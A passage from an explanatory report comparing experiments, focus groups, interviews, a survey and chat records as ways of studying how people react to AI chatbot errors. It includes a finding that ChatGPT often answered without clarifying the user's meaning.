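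Potts and Sudhof also had a stronger AI review 1,044 of the failures. In 79% of them, ChatGPT answered when it should have asked what the user meant. A human adviser who asked first might prevent many such errors, though chat records can't show whether this is true.

### Comparison with the experiments

The table sets these sources beside the rice-cooker experiments.

| | Rice-cooker experiments | Focus groups and interviews | Survey | Chat records |
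|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Imagined purchase | Real course or complaint | General use of AI | Real tasks |
| Selection | Volunteers, randomly assigned to groups | Volunteers with relevant experience | People who had used AI | Conversations, so frequent users count more |
| Reports of feelings | Minutes later | Often weeks or months later | Not tied to one event | None, unless users mention them |
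| Unnoticed errors | Known to the researchers | Missing unless someone points them out | Missing | Detected in part by the labelling AI |

Real situations involve pressures that scripted experiments leave out. Nobody in the rice-cooker experiments had to defend the chatbot's answer in front of a class, and the surgical trials contained no wrong AI commands. But students in a real course also face exams and confusing instructions, and they can't say precisely how much of their stress came from each source.

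Selection can exaggerate or hide distress. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had had a bad experience with a chatbot in the previous six months. Of the 208 who answered the screening survey, 60 were willing to be interviewed and 23 took part, and these may have been the people with the strongest feelings. The interviews therefore can't show how common anger is. Chat records can understate distress, because people who gave up on AI after a bad error no longer appear in them. Volunteers in experiments aren't typical either, but random assignment makes the groups comparable.

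People probably remember dramatic incidents better than small irritations. But only a later interview, not a questionnaire straight after the chat, can show that someone still avoids chatbots months afterwards.

Self-reports can also make a good expert look unhelpful, as they may have done in Dubai. If the lecturers had overlooked the students' mistakes, the students would probably have told the focus groups that their presentations went well.
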